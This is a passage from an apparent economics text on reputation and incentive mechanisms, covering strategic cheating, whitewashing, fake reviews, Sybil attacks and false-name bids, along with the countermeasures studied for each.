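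A strong reputation also makes skimping tempting. Suppose requesters are 99.9% sure that the performer is committed, and they believe that a self-interested one would skimp half the time. One bad rating lowers their confidence only to 99.5%. Each lapse therefore does little damage, but many lapses together destroy the performer's reputation. This gradual loss does not happen when requesters see every action exactly, because a single lapse would then expose the performer, and fear of exposure can keep it careful forever.

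The two results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Fudenberg and Levine fix the initial doubt, consider increasingly patient performers, and measure their payoff from the first round. Cripps and colleagues fix both the doubt and the performer's patience and ask what happens after a very long time. A patient performer can do well for most of the rounds that matter to it and still eventually lose its reputation, which leaves later requesters worse off.

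Once the doubt about the performer's type is gone, behaviour must settle into an equilibrium of the game without that doubt. This could be careless work forever or something like Dellarocas's partial cooperation. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations need a source of fresh uncertainty, such as a performer whose type can change, for example a data centre that might have new managers.

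On eBay, buyers' initial doubt about a seller's type may disappear quickly. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and a survey, and estimated that after 25 transactions buyers could identify the type correctly more than 95% of the time, even though the ratings were biased.

### Building a score in order to cheat

The basic condition compares future profits with the gain from cheating on the current job, so a performer can be honest on small jobs and dishonest on large ones. If *m* is 2 and *δ* is 0.9, its reputation is worth 18, so it will not cheat to gain 10 but will cheat to gain 50. When it plans to leave the market, its reputation is worth nothing and it will cheat for any gain.

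Many reputation scores count all deals equally, which makes it easier for a seller to build a good record on small sales and then cheat on large ones. Suppose a seller earns a profit of 2.50 on each of 95 honest sales at a price of 10, then takes payment for five sales at 1,000 and delivers nothing. Its record is 95% positive, but it has made 237.50 honestly and 5,000 by cheating.

*Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) tested such strategies against five published trust models. The simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were always honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed the strategy under test. All sellers charged the same price for the same product, and an honest sale earned a quarter of that price in profit. A seller who cheated delivered nothing and kept the whole price. Buyers learned the outcome after 14 days.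 Where a model used other buyers' reports, those reports were always honest.

In one strategy, sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, while keeping their share of honest sales above a minimum. In another, they were honest for 45 days, cheated for the 15 days before complaints took effect, and then started again under new names. The table shows a cheating seller's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's over the second half of a 1,000-day run.

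| Trust model | Random cheating | Honest on small sales only | Honest period, then cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen: own experience only | 122 | 146 | 139 |
| Beta Reputation System: pooled counts of honest and dishonest sales | 63 | 126 | 59 |
| TRAVOS: own experience first, then others' reports | 58 | 225 | 74 |
| Yu and Singh: own experience first, then referrals | 82 | 200 | 270 |
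| Basic Trunits: sellers stake trust units on each sale | 0 | 35 | 101 |

Four of the models made random cheating, the kind designers usually test, less profitable than honesty. But every model lost to at least one of the planned strategies, even though Kerr and Cohen had not tried to tune those strategies.

TRAVOS did worse than the Beta system against sellers who cheated on large sales, apparently because its buyers stopped listening to others once they had enough experience of their own, so each buyer had to be cheated before it reacted. Kerr and Cohen's own model, Basic Trunits, did well because a seller must stake more units on a larger sale and loses them if it cheats. But a seller with steady business earns more units than it needs and can use the surplus to cheat.

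These results may exaggerate the danger. Cheats made up two-thirds of the sellers, and because prices were fixed, honest sellers could not charge more for a good reputation as they do in Dellarocas's model. On the other hand, all reports were honest, which made the test easier for the trust models than a real market would be.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) prove that against four families of trust models, including Yu and Singh's, an agent can always find a cycle of cooperating and cheating that it can repeat forever. They also prove that no fixed cycle works forever against a fifth model, AER. Under AER, the number of times an agent must cooperate to regain a given level of trust rises with each cycle.

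Weighting ratings by the size of the deal helps against sellers who save their cheating for large sales. It does not stop a seller who is about to leave from cheating, a problem Kerr and Cohen call extremely difficult. Payments that depend on the outcome can help with both kinds of cheating. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, a performer is paid more for succeeding than for failing, and the difference equals the task's full value. The penalty for failure is therefore larger for more valuable tasks. It also applies in the last round, provided someone can collect the fine after the performer has gone.

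### What a good record is worth on eBay

The theory depends on buyers paying more for a good record. Comparing prices across ordinary sellers is a poor test, because sellers with better records may also sell better goods or write better descriptions. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem with what they describe as the first randomised controlled field experiment on an internet reputation system. An established dealer with a high reputation sold matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, one under the usual name and one under a new name. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price.

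This figure gives a rough value for *m*. If a seller could keep the whole price of a lot by cheating once, but would then lose the 8.1% premium for good, honesty would be worthwhile only if the seller expected at least 13 later sales of the same size. An established dealer can easily expect that many, but an occasional seller may not.

The calculation assumes that cheating once destroys the premium. A second experiment compared new names with and without bad ratings, and the 2003 version of the study by Resnick and colleagues reports that one or two bad ratings made no difference to the price. This may be because newcomers have little reputation to lose.

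*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, another study of eBay, has a model that predicts a stronger reaction. In the model, a seller's first bad rating lowers its sales and prices. The seller then has less to protect, so it makes less effort and gets further bad ratings faster. The model also predicts that sellers with poor records are more likely to leave, and that good sellers may build up a record by buying before they start to sell.

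The postcard experiment measured what buyers would pay, not whether ratings changed how sellers behaved. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied how sellers responded when reports about them on eBay became more accurate. Sellers did not leave at a higher rate, so Klein and colleagues conclude that the market improved mainly because sellers behaved better, rather than because bad sellers were driven out.

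### Past performance in procurement auctions

A buyer that runs its own auctions can decide how much a good record is worth. Suppose it awards contracts worth about 100 and treats each percentage point of past compliance as a price cut of 0.20. A supplier that met 80% of its obligations can bid 11 more than one that met 25% and still tie, so the premium *m* is 11 per contract. If full compliance costs 30 more than cutting corners, and cutting corners once would lose the premium for good, suppliers will comply if *δ* is at least 30/41, or 0.73. The buyer could make less patient suppliers comply by giving past performance more weight.

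Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, studied a large Italian utility company that had awarded contracts on price alone. The company then announced that it would score suppliers' performance and use the scores in future auctions. In *Contractors' Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, a version of the same study, compliance across the 136 items scored rose from 25% to 80%. Another version by Decarolis and colleagues puts the final figure at 90%. All suppliers improved, and they improved most on the items with more weight.

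Prices did not change significantly overall, but they changed over time in a way that fits the theory. Just after the announcement, suppliers bid lower to win contracts on which they could earn a score, in effect investing in a reputation. Once they had good scores, they bid higher to profit from them. Decarolis and colleagues attribute the results mainly to moral hazard, meaning that suppliers could have complied all along but lacked a reason to. The evidence comes from a single company, and a buyer whose suppliers lacked the ability to comply might see much less improvement.

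The same approach could matter for public procurement, which FREE Policy Briefs (2014) puts at about €2.4 trillion in the European Union in 2011, or 19% of GDP. The brief notes that researchers knew little about whether scoring past performance keeps new suppliers out. In the example above, a newcomer that started with a score of 25% would have to bid 11 less than an established rival with 80%. Starting newcomers at 80% would remove that barrier, but it would also give suppliers with poor scores a reason to register new companies.

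## Abandoned names and fabricated records

A supplier with a poor score can register a new company and leave the score behind with the old one. Researchers call this whitewashing. It limits any punishment that works through reputation, because no agent will keep a name that is worth less to it than a new one. Suppose an agent with a good record expects to earn *U* from now on, a newcomer expects to earn *U₀*, and a new name costs *F*. The most that a bad record can cost the agent is then

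*U* − *U₀* + *F*.

If new names are free, the punishment can cost an agent no more than the newcomer's disadvantage.

In the procurement example, a good score was worth 11 per contract and cutting corners once saved 30. If *δ* is 0.9, losing the premium permanently costs a supplier 99, which is more than enough to deter it from cutting corners. But a supplier that can return under a new name loses the premium only until the new company earns a good score.

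| Contracts a new company completes before it earns the premium | Cost of starting again |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 26.8 |
| 4 | 34.0 |

Newcomers therefore go without the premium for at least four contracts, and honest newcomers wait as long as dishonest ones. Shrin (2008) makes the general point in *Lecture 6* that people on the internet have to treat any stranger like the worst person they know. Anyone they treated worse than a stranger would return under a new name.

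### Paying dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) use a repeated game to determine how much cooperation is possible when players can freely change names. In each round, the players meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other player loses 1. After each round, new players replace a fraction *α* of the existing ones. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name, but nobody can tell whether a new name belongs to a new player.

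If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone honest. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and cheat anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, so it has no incentive to break the rule if it has at least an even chance of still being in the game.

The rule fails when players can freely change names, because a player can cheat and then return under a new name to be treated as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. This works in theory, but one mistake or one malicious player ends all cooperation. If 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 has no mistakes.

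In Friedman and Resnick's more robust solution, newcomers pay dues by cooperating with established players, who cheat them some of the time. Suppose *α* is 0.1. In a round when dues are payable, a player who has cheated out of turn and returned as a newcomer has a 90% chance of meeting an established player and losing 2. Otherwise it meets another newcomer and loses the 1 it could have collected in dues. The average loss is 1.9, and the player has a 90% chance of staying long enough to suffer it. For the expected loss to match the gain of 1 from cheating, dues must be payable in 58% of rounds (0.58 × 0.9 × 1.9 ≈ 1).

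In general, the average payoff per round is 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), compared with 1 under full cooperation.

| Share of players replaced each round | Rounds in which newcomers pay dues | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 0.995 |
| 10% | 58% | 0.95 |
| 25% | 76% | 0.86 |

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage. One player's cheating barely changes how a large community treats its newcomers in the next round, so the threat of treating all newcomers worse does not deter cheating. Newcomers must therefore be worse off than established players whether or not anyone has just cheated. The most efficient way to create this gap is to transfer something from newcomers to established players. Limiting newcomers to small deals is less efficient because nobody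 gains what the newcomers lose.

Real communities have imposed their own dues on newcomers. Friedman and Resnick mention that when people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope for the other in return. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but shipped to established buyers at once.

Designers can also optimise the newcomer's starting score. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) finds that giving newcomers the top score produces the most welfare, but prevents whitewashing only under limited conditions. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) suggests using the highest starting score at which getting a new name still isn't worthwhile.

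Other proposals make the treatment of newcomers depend on circumstances. According to *Avoiding Whitewashing in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Resource Sharing Network* (2013), Feldman and colleagues concluded that a network should punish newcomers only when turnover is high, and Lai and colleagues proposed basing the service newcomers receive on how newcomers are currently behaving. Lai and colleagues' proposal shifts some of the dues onto those who misbehave, but Friedman and Resnick's theorem implies that the improvement is slight in a large community.

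A centre that only wants accurate estimates has to mark newcomers down too. If genuine newcomers succeed 80% of the time, restarted failures succeed 30%, and half of new names are restarts, a trust function should start every new name at 0.55. Restarts are hard to count in practice because a rating history ends when its owner drops the name. Cabral suggests that some eBay sellers who leave with poor records may return under another name.

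### Entry fees and one name per person

A fee for each new name creates the same gap without anyone mistreating newcomers. If the organiser shares the fees among all participants, a typical player eventually gets its money back, but people who stay only briefly do not. Others may stay on just to collect a share of the fees. If the organiser keeps the fees, some people won't join.

Friedman and Resnick show that there may be no single fee that suits everyone. Suppose *α* is again 0.1, so a player lasts ten rounds on average and can expect to earn about 10. Suppose also that money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich player from cheating and buying a new name, and no poor player would pay that. A poor player might just join at a fee of 10, but a new name would then cost a rich player the equivalent of only 0.1, so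 the rich would cheat in every round.

Contracts of different sizes cause the same difficulty. In the procurement example, a fee of about 33 would allow new companies to start with the full premium. But a contract ten times as large would need a fee of 333, which would deter a small firm that wanted to bid for one small job.

Friedman and Resnick prefer that an issuer give each person only one special identifier for a particular setting, such as one auction site. People may still use ordinary names there, but others refuse to cooperate with anyone who does. Choosing the special identifier therefore shows that a player can't start again with a new one. Newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment at first, poor players are not priced out, and cooperation is complete apart from mistakes.

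The issuer has to know who the applicants are, but it need not know which identifier each of them uses. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a blind signature, with carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
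3. The applicant takes out the letter and shows it to other people as proof that the identifier is valid.

In the electronic version, the identifier is an encryption key, and multiplying it by a random number serves the same purpose as the envelope. The issuer could still guess who owns an identifier that appears just after someone has applied, so applicants may need to wait before using theirs.

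The scheme excludes anyone who cannot prove their identity to the issuer. It also fails if people lend their identities, although Friedman and Resnick expect most to be reluctant to. For companies, the identifier would have to belong to the owners, since registering another company is easy. The organiser must also decide how much one identifier covers. If it covers every auction site, a cheat cannot escape a bad record by switching sites, but a seller of both sex toys and children's toys may have good reasons to keep the two businesses separate.

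### What a false rating costs

Friedman and Resnick assume that the public record is accurate. An agent that can falsify the record has no need to abandon its name. *On bidder zones, cell phones and ballot stuffing* describes the usual method, ballot stuffing, in which a seller's accomplices "buy" worthless items for tiny sums and leave good ratings. In bad-mouthing, buyers conspire to leave a seller bad ratings, perhaps to help its rivals.

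In a sham sale, the seller can hand back the buyer's payment, so the conspirators lose only the fee *f* that the site charges for each recorded deal. Faking *k* ratings therefore costs *kf*, and it is profitable when the better score earns the seller more than that. Bhattacharjee and Goel used this kind of reasoning to show that a reputation system can resist both forms of fraud if transactions are costly enough.

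How much a false rating earns depends on the trust function. Suppose it weights all reports equally, so a performer's score is its share of good ratings. If *s* of its *n* genuine ratings are good, then *k* false ones raise the score by

*k*(*n* − *s*) / (*n*(*n* + *k*)).

Suppose also that a completed task is worth 300, requesters pay in advance according to the score, and the performer expects five more jobs. Raising its score from 0 to 1 would then be worth 1,500. With a fee of 10, the results are:

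| Genuine record | False ratings | New score | Extra earnings | Fees | Profit from faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 good out of 10 | 1 | 0.64 | 55 | 10 | 45 |
| 6 good out of 10 | 14 | 0.83 | 350 | 140 | 210 |
| 6 good out of 10 | 30 | 0.90 | 450 | 300 | 150 |
| 60 good out of 100 | 1 | 0.604 | 6 | 10 | −4 |

A long genuine record makes faking unprofitable because each false rating changes the score so little. To stop the performer with ten ratings, the site would need a fee of about 55, or 18% of the value of every honest job. If the fee is a percentage of the price, sham sales can be almost free, because a sale at a price of 1 affects the score as much as a sale at 300. Weighting each rating by the sale price prevents this.

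A system that shows only the latest rating is especially easy to defeat. In Dellarocas's example, a bad rating had to cost the seller 100 to deter skimping. If the seller can spend 10 on a sham sale that replaces the bad rating, that rating costs only 10, and the expected punishment for skimping falls from 60 to 6.

Lowering a good rival's score takes fewer false ratings than raising a mediocre score. Five false complaints lower the score of a seller with 9 good ratings out of 10 from 0.9 to 0.6, while a seller with 6 good ratings out of 10 needs 30 false compliments to reach 0.9. The attack may still cost more if the site accepts ratings only from customers, because the attacker then has to buy from the rival and cannot get the money back.

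Deleting bad ratings is the cheapest method. A performer with 60 good ratings out of 100 can raise its score to 0.75 by hiding half of the bad ones, without paying any fees.

### Hotels that anyone can review

In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) tested whether the cost of a false review matters. In 2011, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but only people who had booked a night there through Expedia in the previous six months could review it on Expedia. They compared the two sites' reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized and large American cities.

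Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotels' reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia rather than trying to identify individual fakes. They reasoned that an independent hotel with a small owner has the most to gain from faking, because a false review helps only one hotel, but if the site catches a company that owns forty, all forty can suffer. If fakes are common on TripAdvisor, hotels with more reason to fake should have better reviews there than on Expedia, and their neighbours should have worse ones.

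The results fit this prediction. An independent hotel with a small owner had an estimated seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 reviews, of which 37 gave five stars and 30 gave one or two.

If all reviews counted equally, seven false five-star reviews would raise the average hotel's score from 3.52 to 3.60, while six one-star reviews would lower it to 3.40. These small changes may be enough to reorder hotels that are close together in the rankings. The estimates assume that the two sites' users do not differ in how much they like independent hotels or their neighbours. Mayzlin and colleagues controlled for many hotel features, such as age, class and location, but could not completely rule out such a difference.

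### Buying reviews on Amazon

Requiring a purchase makes a false review more expensive but doesn't prevent it. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 groups, with some 16,000 members each. A reviewer bought the product and left a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the full price. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid the reviewer an average of $6.24. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a "verified purchase".

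He and colleagues calculate what this costs. The seller loses the product, Amazon's commission, sales tax and the fee for sending the refund. For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, one review costs about $19 if Amazon's commission is 8%. Each genuine sale earns the seller $8, so the seller recovers the cost of the review if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24 and a genuine sale earns $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. The purchase requirement therefore discourages makers of good products more than makers of cheaply made ones sold at the same price.

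A false complaint about a rival is a worse investment. The attacker pays the full $25, part of which is the rival's profit, and any customers the complaint drives away may go to another competitor. He and colleagues conclude that such attacks are unlikely on Amazon, unlike on TripAdvisor.

Research assistants followed about 1,500 products whose sellers had asked for fake reviews. The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars before falling back within two to four weeks. Sales rose too, but advertising or price cuts could have caused this. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions behaved like other buyers of reviews but did not get the boost in ratings. Comparing the two groups showed that the fake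 reviews themselves had increased sales substantially.

Economists had disagreed about whether fake reviews mislead people. Dellarocas had shown in theory that if sales rise more and more steeply as a rating improves, the best sellers may buy the most fake reviews, which would make ratings more informative. Mayzlin's model gave the opposite result, and the Amazon data support it. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose sharply, especially for young products, and many of the complaints were about quality. Only 17 of the 1,500 products were in their first week, so few sellers were using fake reviews to launch a new product.

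Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, so sellers had already made their extra sales. A platform may also lack a strong reason to act quickly. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that earns a commission on every sale and has to pay for a more accurate reputation system. Osborne (2026) reports in *Five Stars Only* that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but the bureau has made no finding against the company.

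### Cheaper fakes and higher penalties

Software has since made convincing reviews easier to write. In September 2026, Singapore's competition regulator took action against a man who had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses, as AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports. Packages cost between $139 and $219. He used generative AI to vary the style and add local details and small imperfections, then paid people he had recruited on the messaging service Telegram to post the reviews. He replaced any that a site removed, up to 30% of the number bought.

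The Singapore operation took details from a business's genuine four- and five-star reviews, which makes fakes harder to detect from their wording. Mayzlin and colleagues describe an earlier program by Ott and colleagues that relied partly on genuine hotel reviews being more specific about the hotel's layout. But its examples of fakes came from people who had never visited the hotels.

Penalties can offset some of the fall in the cost of false reviews. If a fraction *p* of false reviews leads to a penalty *P*, the average cost of a false review rises from *f* to *f* + *pP*. In the United States, a federal rule in force since October 2024 allows penalties of more than $53,000 per violation. If one false review in 1,000 led to such a penalty, the average cost would rise by about $53, nearly three times the $19 in the Amazon example.

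The actual chance may be much lower. The Federal Trade Commission took its first public step under the rule in December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes the first two cases, which followed in April and May 2026. In one, which involves both new names and false ratings, the authorities allege that Premium Home Service advertised local repair businesses that did not exist and posted five-star reviews for them.

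Other countries have acted too. In August 2026, a New Zealand court ordered the company behind The TV Shop to pay $1,104,000, partly because its staff had written reviews without disclosing that they worked there. News Wire's *Countdown timers and filtered reviews are now a legal risk* (2026) adds that the company withheld reviews of three stars or fewer unless the customer answered a follow-up email. Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) lists five open British investigations into misleading reviews.

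These cases show that the practices continue, but not how common they are. Fines also work best on companies that regulators can reach. In their sample of products, He and colleagues found trademark records for about 70%, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China.

### Which guarantees survive

The mechanism of Porter and colleagues doesn't use past records, so false ratings cannot affect it, but a performer that can change its name for free can escape its fine. The careless performer, for example, spends 10 on an attempt and succeeds one time in ten. If it claimed to be certain of success, it could win the rendering job, receive 180 if it succeeded and owe 120 if it failed. It would lose 100 on average if it paid its fines, but would make 0.1 × 180 − 10 = 8 on average if it abandoned its name after each failure. Truth-telling is still a dominant strategy if the company collects a deposit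 of 120 before the work starts.

The 2009 mechanism also needs deposits, and it is exposed to false records as well. Truth-telling is a best strategy only when the other agents' ratings are sound, and honest agents will pass on false information if they base their ratings on a record full of sham deals. In the four-agent example, suppose such a record leads everyone else to rate agent 1 at 0.9, although it succeeds only half the time. If agent 1 also claims 0.9, its apparent welfare is 149 and it takes the job from agent 3. The average profits are then:

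| Agent | With accurate records | With the false record, as the centre calculates them | With the false record, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 50.4 | 66.7 | −17.3 |
| Agent 2 | 33.6 | 37.8 | −46.2 |
| Agent 3 | 23.7 | 18.9 | −65.1 |

Under the payments, agent 1 still loses 67.7 if it takes a job that agent 3 would do better, so it has a reason to correct the false record, even if it created that record to raise its prices in another market. If it honestly rates itself at 0.4, trust in it falls to 0.75 and agent 3 keeps the job. But if agent 1 wants the job for an outside benefit worth more than 67.7, the allocation will be wrong, and agents 2 and 3 will lose money they had good reason to expect to make.

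A victim of bad-mouthing is less able to correct its reputation. If false complaints lead the others to rate agent 3 at 0.6, its own honest rating of 0.9 raises trust in it only to 0.63, and agent 2 gets the job. Even if agent 3 claimed it was certain to succeed, trust would rise only to 0.64.

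## One agent with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one participant forges several identities that the others take for separate participants. The term comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002). Unlike whitewashing, in which a participant uses one identity after another, a Sybil attack uses several at the same time. A seller can use each identity to rate the others, and so get false ratings without recruiting accomplices. A participant can also bid under several identities at once or collect a payment under each.

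### Telling names apart

Douceur studied networks in which computers store files or run calculations for one another. Such a network may copy a file to several machines so that one dishonest machine cannot destroy it, but the copies give no protection if one owner runs all the machines. Without a trusted authority, a computer can find out whether two names belong to different machines only by setting a test that one machine could not pass alone. For example, it can send each name a different puzzle that takes a minute to solve and demand all the answers within one minute.

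Douceur proves that such tests have four weaknesses:

- The puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine. A machine with ten times that power can pass under ten names.
- If the names take the test at different times, a single machine can pass under any number of names, one after another.
- If the network accepts any newcomer that three accepted names vouch for, a machine with four times the minimum power can pass under three names, which can then vouch for as many others as it likes.
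- If participants rely on vouching but run their tests at different times, even the weakest machine can multiply. With 300 honest participants and three vouchers per newcomer, it can get 100 names accepted.

The tests therefore work only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and each newcomer needs more endorsements than there are faulty machines. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

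### Splitting a bid

In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) studied what happens to a truthful mechanism when one agent can use several names. They call a mechanism false-name-proof if, for every agent, reporting its true type under one name is a dominant strategy. The VCG mechanism is not false-name-proof.

Suppose a company needs two tasks done, which are worth 20 together and nothing separately. A rival can do both for 10, but its costs are mostly fixed, so doing only one would also cost it 10. Agent 1 can do each task for 2. The efficient choice is agent 1, and the VCG mechanism pays it as follows:

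| How agent 1 takes part | Payment | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name that does both tasks | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Two names that do one task each | 8 + 8 = 16 | 4 | 12 |

Under one name, agent 1 saves the company from paying the rival's cost of 10. Under two names, the company would have to go back to the rival if either name were missing. The centre therefore pays each name 10 minus the other name's cost of 2, which in effect rewards the same saving of 6 twice.

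False names can also send the work to the wrong agent. If agent 1's true cost were 6 per task, the rival should do the work. But agent 1 could enter under two names and claim a cost of 1 under each. It would receive 9 per name, or 18 in total, for work that costs it 12. The same lie under one name would bring in only 10.

The auctions that Yokoo and colleagues study sell goods instead of buying work, but the same trick works. In one of their examples, a bidder values each of two goods at 7, and a rival will pay 12 for the pair. The bidder pays 12 for both goods under one name, but only 10 under two names, 5 for each good.

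### Why efficiency has to give way

A different payment rule would not solve the problem. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for bundles of goods can be both efficient and false-name-proof. The steps of their proof carry over to the two tasks:

1. Suppose two separate agents can each do one of the tasks for 2. An efficient mechanism hires them both. It would still do so if one of them had a cost of 7.90, and it would have to pay that agent at least 7.90 to make the work worthwhile. An agent with a cost of 2 could claim 7.90, so it must receive at least that much too. Together, the two agents receive at least 15.80.
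2. Now suppose one agent can do both tasks for 2 each. It could pose as the two agents in step 1, so a false-name-proof mechanism must pay it at least 15.80 under its own name.
3. Finally, suppose this agent's true cost is 6 per task. An efficient mechanism gives the work to the rival, and the agent earns nothing. But by claiming a cost of 2 per task, the agent would receive at least 15.80 for work that costs 12. Telling the truth is then no longer its best strategy.

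The theorem requires reporting truthfully under one name to be a dominant strategy and the outcome to be efficient for every combination of types, including those with a rival who is useful only for both tasks together. If the types are more restricted, the VCG mechanism can be safe from false names. Suppose the rival could do either task alone for 5. If one of agent 1's names were absent, the company would replace only that name, so each name would receive 5. Agent 1 would get 10, the same as under one name.

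Yokoo and colleagues show more generally that the VCG mechanism is false-name-proof if a participant never adds more to the total surplus when more others are present. With the rival whose costs are fixed, each of agent 1's names adds 6 if the other name is present and nothing if it is absent, which violates the condition. With the rival who charges 5 per task, each name adds 3 either way. Agents' reports must also satisfy the condition, because one agent's foolish lie could make false names profitable for another.

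With a single task, an agent that bids under a second name can only add a competitor, so the reverse Vickrey auction and the single-task rule of Porter and colleagues are safe. When tasks are worth more together than apart, their rule for multiple tasks has the same weakness as VCG, because the two rules are identical when every performer is certain to succeed.

A company could protect itself by accepting only bids for both tasks. Agent 1 would then receive 10 no matter how many names it used. But two specialists who could each do one task for 2 could not bid separately, and the company would hire the rival at a cost of 10 instead of 4.

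*On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (2024) finds that, even for a single item, lotteries and other mechanisms that do not always choose a bidder with the highest value cannot be both Sybil-proof and truthful when values are private. In a simple example from Yokoo and colleagues, a seller sets a price and draws the winner at random from everyone willing to pay it, so a bidder can improve its chances by entering more names. The 2024 paper also shows that requiring extra names to be unprofitable only on average allows more designs, including some that leave bidders better off than a second-price auction does.

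False names are a restricted form of collusion, since several real agents could follow the same plan. But a mechanism that prevents one may not prevent the other. The random draw gives a group of real bidders no reason to lie, but it rewards false names. Now suppose one bidder values two goods at 10 and 9, a second values them at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. The VCG mechanism is false-name-proof in this case, but the bidders can still gain by colluding. If both are honest, each pays 8 for its favourite. If both pretend to want only their favourite, each gets it for free.

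### Four names in the 2009 mechanism

Ramchurn and colleagues do not discuss multiple identities, but their payment rule lets us calculate what an owner could gain from them. An agent that does no work receives the value of a successful task, minus the winner's cost and minus the agent's own *B*, which the centre calculates from the worst ratings the agent could have given.

In a simple example, a task is worth 1 and only one agent can perform it. This performer has no costs and succeeds 80% of the time. Ratings must lie between 0.6 and 1, and trust is their average. The performer and one reporter both honestly rate the performer 0.8. To find the reporter's *B*, the centre replaces the reporter's rating with 0.6, which lowers trust to 0.7. The reporter therefore earns 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 on average. It would earn the same if it lowered its rating to 0.6, because its rating does not affect its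 own *B* and nobody else could do the task.

Now suppose the reporter registers as four agents. The centre averages five ratings, one from the performer and four from the reporter.

| Names | Rating from each name | *B* for each name | Profit per name | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.8 | (4 × 0.8 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.6 | (0.8 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

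In the last row, each name's low rating reduces the *B* of the other three. The performer still gets the task and succeeds 80% of the time, so each name earns 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. The truthfulness proof does not rule this out, because it applies to each name's profit separately.

An agent with *n* names earns a total of 0.2*n*/(*n* + 1) from honest ratings, which is always less than 0.2, but 0.2*n*²/(*n* + 1) from low ratings, which grows without limit. With nine names, it would earn 1.62 from low ratings, more than the task is worth even if it succeeds. The centre must also pay the performer an average of 0.8, because nobody else can do the work. If the agent gives low ratings under four names, the centre pays a total of 1.44 on average for work with an expected value of 0.8.

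Several obvious repairs fail. If the centre fixes *B* at 0.6 for everyone, ratings no longer affect it, but each name then earns 0.2, so four names earn 0.8. Limiting the names' combined weight in the trust function does not help either. Suppose a hundred names share a weight of 0.1 and the performer's own rating has the remaining 0.9. If the names all give a rating of 0.6, trust falls to 0.78 and each name earns 0.02. The centre pays every name for the same fall in trust, so their total profit is 2.

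An entry fee of 0.16 per name would wipe out the profit from four names, but it would also keep out an honest reporter, who earns only 0.1. A refundable deposit would ensure that the owner paid the 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 it owed when the task failed, but it would not reduce the average profit of 0.64, which already takes that loss into account.

Checking identities would stop a single owner, but four separate reporters could make the same gain by agreeing to report 0.6. Each would earn 0.16 instead of 0.04. They would not need to pay one another, and none could gain by breaking the agreement. In this example, the lie costs only the centre. If there were several performers, the reporters would also have to avoid changing who got the task, since a worse choice would reduce their payments.

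### Scores based on who trusts whom

Extra names can also distort the trust function. Many systems treat ratings as a graph, in which an arrow from one agent to another shows how much the first trusts the second. They give more weight to ratings from agents that others trust. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, is one such system. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2011), a textbook chapter by Friedman, Resnick and Sami, surveys these systems, and Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, sets out the main results on Sybil attacks.

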